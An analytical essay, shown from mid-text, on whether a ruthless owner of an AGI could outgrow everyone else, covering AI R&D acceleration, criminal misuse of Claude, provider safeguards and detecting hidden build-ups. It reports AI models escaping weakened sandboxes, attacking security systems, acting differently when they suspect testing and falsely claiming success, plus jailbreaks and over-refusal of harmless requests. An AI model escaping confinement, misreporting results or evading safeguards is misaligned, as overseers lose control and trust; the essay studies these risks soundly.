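This average covers a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's economists, both work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a METR research note (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

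The reported fourfold gain is also weak evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such gains accurately. Faster coding can also exaggerate the effect. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a discussion of what this implied, prompted by METR researcher Kwa, one reader considered a case where coding takes half of everyone's time and the rest of the work can't be skipped. Even instant coding would then at most double what they finish.

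Tests of AI working alone have had less dramatic results. In one, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which people had already made 33 times faster. Human experts needed about 16 hours of work for every further 1%, and The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and may clear the low branches very quickly but still leave the high ones to people.

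The strongest evidence of acceleration came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the speedup.

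Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling were accurate and carried over fully to research, it would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the new model was less than about 4.5 points ahead of the old one. But these polls were informal and had the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

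Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work such as running a factory.

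Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the removed details could help others go faster. Quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

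A doubling of the pace doesn't prove that progress would keep accelerating on its own, since Anthropic was also adding chips while AI was helping its researchers. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. If the trend continues, the 9% figure will soon be out of date.

### Who gains from the feedback

All of this happened inside a large company that could run far more experiments than a lone owner with the same model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

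So far, better algorithms also seem to help large developers more than lone owners. By another estimate in the same paper, they make training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. This may partly be because researchers look for methods that suit the biggest computers, and a clever owner might find some that suit small ones.

How companies use their improvements matters just as much. If Anthropic releases a better model to everyone on the same day, every owner can benefit and nobody gets a head start from it, whereas keeping the model for its own research gives Anthropic the head start. METR's report covered several unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a fairly small gap in skill between AI providers could become a very large gap in power if progress accelerated.

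AI could also get much better at AI research without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because software and mathematics are easy to check. A bad actor who was months ahead in programming might still build robots no faster than his neighbours. He could do great harm with better software, but his share of the world's factories would hardly change.

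### How long the others would have to wait

The table shows how long a head start would have to be, at a given doubling time, for its owner to draw level with everyone else. It compares the bad actor with Davidson's trillion-dollar company and with a country that has a quarter of the world's resources. It assumes that the others don't grow until the head start is over and that everyone then grows at the same rate.

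| Doubling time | Owner with a millionth of what the others have | Company with $1 trillion against $400 trillion | Country with a quarter of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 8.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 30 days | 598 days | 259 days | 48 days |
| 7 days | 140 days | 61 days | 11 days |

Decent owners might hesitate for 48 days, but probably not for 598 days while somebody else doubles their holdings every month. An early advantage is therefore much more dangerous if a large company or a government has it than if one owner among a million does. If doubling times fall to about a week, the single owner becomes dangerous too, because the 598 days shrink to about 140, and people might spend that long arguing about what to do. Davidson thinks factories could double in weeks at the limits of technology, but he does not expect this immediately after AGI.

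A shorter delay would be enough if the bad actor kept growing faster after the others had started. He would need methods that they couldn't copy or refused to use, and his own supply of chips, energy and materials. If growth also speeds up with size, he would need the others to stay divided, because together they would grow far faster than he could.

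## Whether ruthless owners accumulate resources faster

A ruthless owner who starts with a millionth of what everyone else has must double his holdings about 20 more times than they do to catch up. If his holdings grew 10% faster than theirs, he would gain one doubling for every ten of theirs and catch up only after theirs had doubled 200 times, which is more growth than the solar system could support. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use, so if holdings grew in step with energy use, there would be room for about 44 doublings. To catch up within that limit, he would have to grow about 45% faster than everyone else, so a slight gain in efficiency from having no scruples would not be enough.

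### What scruples might cost

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose out in the very long run even if people solved AI alignment. He imagines that everyone has an AI assistant that makes money for them, fights for them and protects them. People's own work would then no longer need to be competitive, but their values might still hold them back. Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false, and lists several ways it could fail.

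The most familiar reason ruthless owners might accumulate resources faster is that good people refuse to lie, cheat or steal. Good people may also reject a profitable plan because it involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A ruthless owner with an AGI might, for instance, drive people off land he wanted or build power plants that poisoned the neighbours. Carlsmith points out that liberal societies' record of success, which reassures some people, covers only about a century and a few of the possible ways to organise a society.

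Decent owners may also be unwilling to run risks that other people would share. Suppose that skipping safety tests lets an owner build faster but might cause a disaster. A disaster that hit everyone equally would not reduce his share of the total, so if he cares only about that share, he has little reason to be careful.

Carlsmith also worries that people who stop to reflect will lose to people who don't, even if the hasty ones make mistakes by their own standards. A personal AGI would reduce this handicap, because it could do a year's thinking about a plan in much less time. But a decent owner might also want to consult the people the plan affects, and they would still need time to read about it, argue and vote.

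Decent owners are also handicapped by the need to protect vulnerable humans. If keeping a family safe costs an owner $1 million a year, that is 10% of a $10 million fortune but only 0.1% of a $1 billion one, so the expense would matter less as the fortune grew. But a ruthless owner could still threaten the family to make the decent owner give in.

Finally, some agents may not care whether their successors share their values, so they can skip checking. This would help an AI with no particular attachment to its goals much more than it would help a human bad actor. He wants to be in charge himself, so each time his AGI builds a better one, he needs to make sure the new system will still obey him.

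An audience member objected that bad values can have disadvantages too. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search all possible value systems for one that beats good values. In the personal AGI scenario, the comparison includes only the ruthless people who own an AGI. Some of them might spend their money on palaces or revenge, which would slow them down more than a conscience would.

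### An owner who wants only growth

Carlsmith's hardest case is the "locust", his name for an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn nearly everything there to travel 1% faster to the next one. To keep up, a rival that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paper clips, would have to destroy the resources it wanted.

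Ordinary rivals can bargain to avoid such waste, just as two AGI holders could both gain by splitting everything instead of fighting. If each rival burns a fifth of its galaxies to move faster, both do better by agreeing to slow down. A locust would refuse this deal because it counts the burnt fifth as a success. It would also refuse to limit its weapons if it enjoyed building them, so a rival that held back in the hope of cooperation would lose.

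Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would probably require somebody to stop people from creating locusts, or at least to keep them from growing powerful. This frightens him because it requires a lot of top-down control, which the people in charge might misuse.

One commenter on the talk thought the danger was smaller because defence would probably have the advantage in space. The commenter put this at perhaps 80% likely, so letting locusts do as they liked might lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith had already expressed surprise in the talk at how confident people were about defence's advantage. The commenter also seems to assume that locusts take nothing if defence has the advantage. Even then, locusts could reach unclaimed galaxies first and defend them against everyone else.

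A 1% advantage in speed can matter in a race where the first to arrive gets everything. It matters much less on Earth, where nearly everything useful already has an owner. A faster-growing owner would have to buy resources from other owners or take them by force.

Even very ruthless people are not quite like locusts, because they want to be safe, comfortable or admired, and others can offer them these things or threaten to take them away. But an owner could order his AGI to grow as fast as possible and then stop paying attention, and it would behave much like a locust until he changed the order. Carlsmith also thinks competition may gradually push agents in this direction, because those who start to value money or power for its own sake may outgrow those who want it for some other purpose.

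### What ruthlessness costs

Another audience member asked Carlsmith why he expected competition to erode goodness, when markets reward companies for giving people what they want. He answered that markets serve people in proportion to their money, and that what those people want may not be good. By that reasoning, though, markets would favour decency at the start of the personal AGI scenario, because decent owners would have nearly all the money and a bad actor would have to seem trustworthy to sell them anything.

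Known cheats have fewer people to trade with, and those who remain may charge more for the risk. An owner who refuses to pay a supplier saves money once but then has to find another supplier. If his partners cheat him, he can't safely take them to court. Banks may close his accounts, the police may seize what he owns, and his victims may join forces against him.

The risk of seizure can cancel out a large advantage in growth. Suppose decent owners double their holdings every year, while a criminal triples his but has a one-in-three chance each year of losing everything. On average he does no better than they do, since two-thirds of three is two. If he starts with a millionth of what the others have, he needs 34 years to catch up, and his chance of lasting that long is about one in a million. If the annual risk of losing everything is only 10%, his chance is nearly 3%, and the chance that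 at least one of ten such criminals succeeds is about one in four.

The police would also have to catch criminals sooner as growth sped up. If an AGI let decent owners double their holdings every month and a criminal triple his, the police would need a one-in-three chance of catching him each month to cancel his advantage on average. Investigations and trials that take years would be almost useless against him.

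An AGI would eliminate some of the disadvantages of ruthlessness. A criminal whose AGI does the work of programmers, accountants and managers doesn't have to find people willing to work for him, and an obedient AGI won't inform on him or demand a larger share. But he still needs chips, land and electricity. At first he might buy them through a company with a good reputation. This is harder to do with orders worth billions, so until he has self-replicating production, a bad reputation would hurt him more as he grew.

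He would also still need a way to make other people keep their promises. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude. Customers got a different model and software that stole their login details. An AGI could help a buyer spot such a trick, but the seller would have an AGI too. Someone who can't go to court has to rely on careful checking, payment on delivery or threats.

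How much a ruthless owner would fear seizure depends on what he owns. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the European police agency's assessment of organised crime online, identifies cryptocurrencies and resilient dark-web markets as obstacles to policing. A factory is much harder to hide or move than a cryptocurrency account, so an owner who wants to grow by building factories must turn his hidden money into property that the police can seize.

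Coalitions against cheats could become more effective if AGIs make organising as easy as Krier expects, since victims could then agree on a boycott within hours. The bad actor could ignore all these penalties only if he were strong enough to resist everyone who tried to impose them, and by then he would already have most of the power his faster growth was supposed to bring him.

### What people have gained by misusing AI

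Today's crime is only weak evidence about owners of an AGI. Criminals mostly use AI systems that they don't control, depend on other people for most of what they need, and have no factories that build factories. AI companies can publish only the cases they detect. But these cases give some idea of how much people gain by being ruthless when honest people can use the same AI.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks and steal data, then threatened to publish it. The criminal also used Claude to analyse the victims' finances, work out how much to demand and write the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but Anthropic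 does not report what anyone paid. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the criminal would have made $8.5 million. That is a lot for one person to make in a month, but only about 2% of the $400 million that the bad actor in the earlier example starts with.

Criminals asked for more money in 2026. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Other affiliates broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

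One attacker in this group also claimed to have earned money lawfully from two of the companies he had extorted. He said they had paid him $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws, as many companies pay outsiders to do. Others demanded far larger ransoms, which may make crime look more profitable to somebody with these skills, but victims often refuse to pay, while an honest researcher can keep reporting flaws for years without hiding. The comparison also leaves out nearly all the other ways people earn a living with AI, which none of these reports measures.

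Others cheat individuals instead. A Chinese studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and play the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. The studio also had to hire real people for video calls, because users became suspicious without them, and disguise the apps to hide their purpose from app stores. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income.

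The FBI has begun to count losses from online crime involving AI. In 2025 its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint but made up only around 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all online crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the true AI figure may be higher. Victims' losses are also not the same as criminals' profits.

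About 70% of these AI-related losses came from investment scams, in which people hand over money expecting it to grow. This resembles the danger that decent owners will entrust their savings to a ruthless owner. Investment fraud also ranked first in losses among all online crimes in IC3's 2025 ranking, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email fraud at $3 billion.

Governments also misuse AI, though not always for money. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002, that targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, but sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The group wanted intelligence, which is hard to value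 in dollars. Government hackers also have much less reason to fear their own country's police, so the case is weak evidence about the risks a private owner would face.

Anthropic banned the accounts involved in all these cases, which took ten days for GTG-1002. It separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer distinguished the most dangerous users. A ban is a much smaller setback for a criminal than losing everything. One operator, whose platform secretly supplied Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, was back within days of a ban.

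### Whether the gains compound

In its 2026 report, Anthropic concludes that AI makes attacks much cheaper but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. If an attack that used to cost $10,000 now costs $1,000, a victim who would pay $5,000 becomes worth attacking, so criminals can attack many more people. Europol expects them to use AI agents to run entire operations with little human involvement, according to ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*.

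But a fixed income from theft adds a smaller percentage to a bad actor's holdings each year. Suppose the bad actor with $400 million received all $893 million that Americans and others reported losing to AI-related crime in 2025, and the same amount every year after that. His holdings would more than triple in the first year but grow by only 11% in the tenth. He would then have $9.3 billion, or about 0.002% of the rest of the world's $400 trillion, even if nobody else's holdings had grown.

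To keep more than tripling his holdings, he would have to steal more than three times as much each year as the year before. By the fourth year, he would need to steal about $30 billion, more than all the online crime losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. By then, his victims would have become much harder to rob or much more determined to find him. He could put the stolen money into ordinary businesses, but it would grow no faster than an honest owner's.

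Some criminals have used what they stole to commit more crimes. They steal the digital keys that give a company's software access to its AI provider. With these keys, they can run AI at the victim's expense and make their activity look like the victim's. The Russian-speaking criminal who had demanded up to $2.5 million stole such keys from a company in the AI industry and immediately began using them. A follow-on campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt to get it failed. ShinyHunters affiliates used another stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organisations and build a shop for stolen payment cards.

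Here one theft does help the thief commit the next. But the stolen key stops working once its owner notices and cancels it, so the thief has to keep stealing keys to maintain the same computing power. An honest owner who buys a processor can still use it next year and can add another.

Companies that copy AI models might gain a more lasting advantage. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. This is a normal technique when the better model's owner agrees, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it secretly with Claude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the largest operation, which Anthropic links to Alibaba, sent Claude nearly three million requests a day at its peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The copying is far less harmful than extortion, but it directly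 improves the company's AI, which the company can use to earn more or do more research.

A developer that copies the leader's answers can catch up with what the leader already offers, but it would need its own improvements to pull ahead. If everyone already has the same AGI, nobody gains by copying it. A ruthless owner would benefit most if some people had better AGIs than others, because he might start with a weak system and steal a much better one.

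## Whether a bad actor would have an obedient system as strong as everyone else's

In the thought experiment with a million identical AGIs, each ruthless owner has a system as good as anyone's that does whatever he says. In late 2026, an ordinary customer has to choose between a stronger model and a more obedient one, because companies that rent out the strongest models block some requests, while the models anyone can download and alter are a few months behind.

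### Who gets the strongest models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to offer these capabilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else gets a version that is supposed to refuse such work.

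Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. The company released version 5.2 of both in November on the same terms. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most customers lose little by this. In a test of scientific research reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

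OpenAI has since added another tier, a specialised security model that it announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and released first to a limited number of customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

More organisations are also getting access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those using its security models. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If there were 5,000 of them and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to misuse the access, the chance that at least one was willing would be above 99%. But that person would have to use an account that OpenAI had approved and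 was monitoring.

The restrictions also have to cover more models as ordinary ones improve. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday work, but with its safeguards off, the model rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known software flaws. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use, found 78.3%. Anthropic now requires security teams to apply for the advanced cyber functions of Opus 5.5 as well.

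### When a government cuts everyone off

Governments can also change who has access. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. Most customers waited about 18 days to regain access.

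The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

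Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow weakness. If those people had been relying on Fable to protect them, they would have lost that protection immediately, while anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer would have been unaffected. A shutdown meant to stop a few bad actors could therefore take protection away from decent people who use hosted models but leave the most dangerous people who run their own with working systems.

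### How much a lag of a few months protects

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Suppose people with open models grow their holdings along the same path as people with the best models, but four months later. If holdings double once a year, people with the best models have about 26% more at any given time. If holdings double every 30 days, they have 16 times as much, and if holdings double every week, about 145,000 times as much.

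A bad actor who relied on open models would therefore lose little ground if growth were slow, so decent owners couldn't count on their lag to hold him back. If growth were very fast, the lag would give an enormous advantage to whoever had the best systems, which would be reassuring only if the bad actor didn't have them.

If AI improves nearly twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimated for Anthropic's recent models, an open model that stays four months behind will be nearly twice as far behind in ability as before. Its users are even further behind the AI companies, which have models they haven't released.

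The outcome of a single cyberattack depends on how defenders use their head start. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that each new generation of Claude has left fewer and subtler flaws for the next to find. A criminal who gets a similar open model four months later will find many of the easy flaws already fixed, if people have installed the updates.

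The lag also limits what a thief gains by stealing a frontier model. Unless he can improve it, his advantage will last only about four months, until anyone can download a model about as good. During that time, he has what the scenario gives every bad actor, a leading system with no provider to refuse his requests. Insiders at an AI company could have the same, and so could a government that ran its own copy.

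### The same model with a larger budget

Two people with the same model can get very different amounts of work from it, depending on how much they spend. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, so $20 a month buys half a million tokens and $10 million a month buys 250 billion. Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

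Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. That adds up to about 22 years of work by one agent. A lone agent might need less time because it wouldn't have to coordinate with others, but an owner who could afford only one would still finish years later.

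The gap between an individual and an AI company is much larger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "powerful AI" that he thinks could arrive within a few years. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A bad actor who stole this AI but had enough processors for only a hundred copies would be far better off than before, yet he would be competing with a company that could run at least 10,000 times as many.

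Limited computing power is a much weaker defence against someone who wants to commit one serious crime. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million and produced fixes for 948 potential flaws, which works out to about $1,300 per flaw. The smallest ransom demanded in the extortion campaign against 17 organisations was $75,000. A criminal who collected that much could pay for nearly 60 flaws at the same price, if he had a model as good as OpenAI's.

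Public institutions can outspend a bad actor, though. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with OpenAI. Even if all of these were input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, they would cost $2.4 million a month at Fable 5.2's standard price of $8 per million. NATO may pay OpenAI much less, but few criminals could afford even a fraction of $2.4 million a month for long.

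### What a provider can refuse or notice

A provider can restrain a renter in several ways. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. It can also watch an account for suspicious patterns over time and close it. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so two people who ask for the same thing may get different answers.

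Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that somebody who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only more harmless material. This also blocks some honest users. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and some of the affected requests were harmless.

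Each safeguard sometimes fails. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the other safeguards would also have to fail. Repeated attempts also leave a record, which is one reason providers monitor accounts as well as individual requests.

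Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that nobody can trick, and it expects that someone will eventually get past a wide range of Fable's restrictions at once. It tries to make this difficult and to detect it quickly. It therefore required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, although this was costly for its business.

These safeguards screen mainly for cyberattacks and dangerous biology, so they are much better suited to catching a hacker than a person who is quietly becoming very powerful. A ruthless owner who uses his AGI to trade shares, design robots and buy land is asking for the same help as thousands of honest businesses. If he followed Tyre's plan for a gradual takeover, his provider might see no reason to refuse anything until shortly before the end.

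A provider could also look for unusually fast growth, but it would need to know a lot about its customers' affairs. Some people who want everyone to have a personal AI would object. Alex Komoroske, who runs the software company Common Tools, argues in Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that everybody deserves a "Private Intelligence that works only for them". Under his proposal, people could share the underlying models and computers, but nobody else could see their data, and no algorithm could analyse it without their permission.

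Komoroske worries about companies that manipulate their users, and he doesn't discuss users who want to harm others. A provider that followed his rules could still train its model to refuse harmful requests, but it would struggle to notice a customer who kept trying or whose requests were dangerous only in combination. Anthropic is preparing a compromise for businesses, in which automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's own systems. Komoroske would presumably still want customers to be free to turn the checks off.

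### What changes when the owner holds the model

Someone who has a model's weights, or trained parameters, can avoid nearly all these restraints. No provider can see their requests or cut off their access, and they can alter the model so that it refuses less. If the developer later discovers that people are using the model for crimes, it can keep the next version private but can't take back the copies people already have.

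The owner still needs processors and electricity, and the police can still arrest him. But they would have to find out what he was doing without help from the company that made his AGI. An AI company that bans an account can warn other companies or the authorities, but the developer of an open model may never learn that the owner exists.

Having a model's weights does not guarantee that it will obey, because AI models sometimes break limits that nobody wanted them to break. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to confine an AI). Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while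 Astra never did.

These results suggest that companies are getting better at making AIs stay within their instructions, though suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If the progress is real, decent owners will be able to trust their AGIs with more. A ruthless owner will benefit too, since he has even more reason than they do to fear an AGI that does something unexpected and gives him away.

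### Whether AGIs with good values would settle the dispute

Amodei compares AIs that simply follow instructions to a country of mercenaries and asks whether terrorists could use some of them to cause far more destruction. If every AGI had good values of its own, a bad actor's system would refuse to help him hurt people, and the danger would be much smaller.

Herd answers that the people who build and own AGIs will prefer obedient ones. Ruthless owners have the strongest reason to avoid an AGI that refuses. If a thousand AGIs in a million would obey any order, the ten ruthless owners would look for those. Value alignment would therefore have to be nearly universal to settle the dispute, and a single good open-weight model that people could make obedient might be enough to keep it from becoming so.

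The products on sale in 2026 fit this prediction only in part. Fable and Astra refuse some of their users' orders, so companies can evidently sell systems that don't do everything the customer wants. But the companies decide what to forbid and can lift the restrictions for customers they trust. The models obey the company first and the customer second, which is roughly what Herd would lead us to expect from developers who want to stay in charge.

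Customers have also pushed for fewer refusals. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many people found Fable's safeguards too broad, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The company says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the requests it stopped blocking were ones it should have allowed. But a less careful competitor could please the same customers by removing useful restrictions.

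Even an AGI with excellent values could help with something terrible if its owner lied about the purpose, as the GTG-1002 hackers did when they told Claude they were testing defences. A more intelligent system would be harder to fool, but its owner could still control much of what it saw, and it would have to decide how suspicious to be of somebody who was probably honest.

A mixture of value-aligned and obedient AGIs could put decent owners at a disadvantage. Suppose they suspect that somebody is building weapons in a hidden factory, and they ask their AGIs to break into his network to check. The AGIs might refuse because the evidence is weak and hacking is illegal, while his own AGI does whatever he says. Some security researchers already describe a milder version of this problem, according to The Vanguard USA. They say Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use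 open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

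## Whether a hidden build-up could be noticed and stopped

If decent owners' AGIs might refuse to break into a suspect's network on weak evidence, a lot depends on how much evidence the suspect leaves in the open. A ruthless owner with a tiny share could try to grow until he was larger than everyone else combined, but he would have to stay hidden for a long time. Or he could attack while still small, which would take much less secrecy but a much better weapon, one that didn't require a large share.

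### What the growth would look like from outside

Suppose the bad actor starts with $400 million, a millionth of what everyone else has, and doubles it every 30 days while everyone else's wealth stays the same. Assume also that he spends it all on computing, which costs $40 million per megawatt (MW) to build, and powers it with solar panels, which need roughly ten hectares per MW of steady supply. These are round numbers, but an error of a factor of two would shift the dates by only a month.

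| Day | Holdings | Computing | Area of solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | 10 MW | 1 km² |
| 90 | $3.2 billion | 80 MW | 8 km² |
| 197 | $38 billion | 946 MW | 95 km² |
| 300 | $410 billion | 10,000 MW | 1,000 km² |
| 598 | $400 trillion | 10 million MW | 1 million km² |

On day 197 he would have as much computing power as the largest AI data centre now operating, which is Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. That would still be less than 0.01% of what everyone else has. By the time he matched everyone else, his computers would use about three times as much electricity as the world does today, and his panels would cover an area the size of Egypt.

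At 10 MW he would be hard to tell from any other business. He would have a few thousand processors, and his landlord, electricity company and chip supplier would know about him but have no reason to worry. At 80 MW he would probably need a new grid connection, which takes planning and permission. At 1,000 MW he would need power lines, a large construction site and a noticeable share of the chip industry's output. Epoch AI's ranking is evidence that outsiders can track sites this large.

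He could split the 946 MW among 95 ordinary-looking sites and hold them through different companies. But then he would have 95 landlords and 95 electricity contracts, and he would have to open another 95 sites the next month. The few companies that make advanced chips could still add up his orders if they found out who was behind them. Factories would also need truckloads of metal, chemicals and machine parts.

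An owner who buys what he needs would therefore probably become easy to notice within the first year, long before he was dominant. Faster growth would leave less time to react. If his holdings doubled every week, he would match Colossus 2 after 46 days, possibly before an inspector could get a warrant.

### Building where nobody looks

Herd answers that the owner wouldn't have to buy much, because his factories underground or in space would build more factories. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he says robotics is improving fast enough to allow this.

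The plan assumes several technologies that nobody has yet. The robots must be able to mine, build and repair without human help, and the AGI must be able to run them and improve itself. The factory must also make nearly everything it contains, including advanced chips. If it can't make one essential part, the owner has to keep ordering it, and his orders will double every month along with the factory.

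Going underground would hide the buildings but not their energy use. Solar panels have to be on the surface, and a nuclear reactor needs fuel that governments already watch closely. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a buried 946 MW site would have to shed as much heat as one above ground. A thermal camera might show a warm river or a hillside where snow never settled. The deep ocean would hide the heat better, but the robots would have to build everything there.

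Space has plenty of sunlight and room, and few people would be looking there. But a rocket launch is very hard to hide, and its cargo would have to include everything the first factory needed. Herd expects remote self-replicating production to come some years after AGI, by which time other owners would also have better rockets and telescopes.

Hiding would also slow him down. Suppose that owners who build in the open double their holdings every 30 days, and that digging tunnels and avoiding suppliers lengthens his doubling time to 33 days. After a year, his holdings relative to theirs would have fallen by more than half. A hidden build-up works only if the others grow more slowly than he does, so Herd must assume that they hesitate as well as that he stays hidden.

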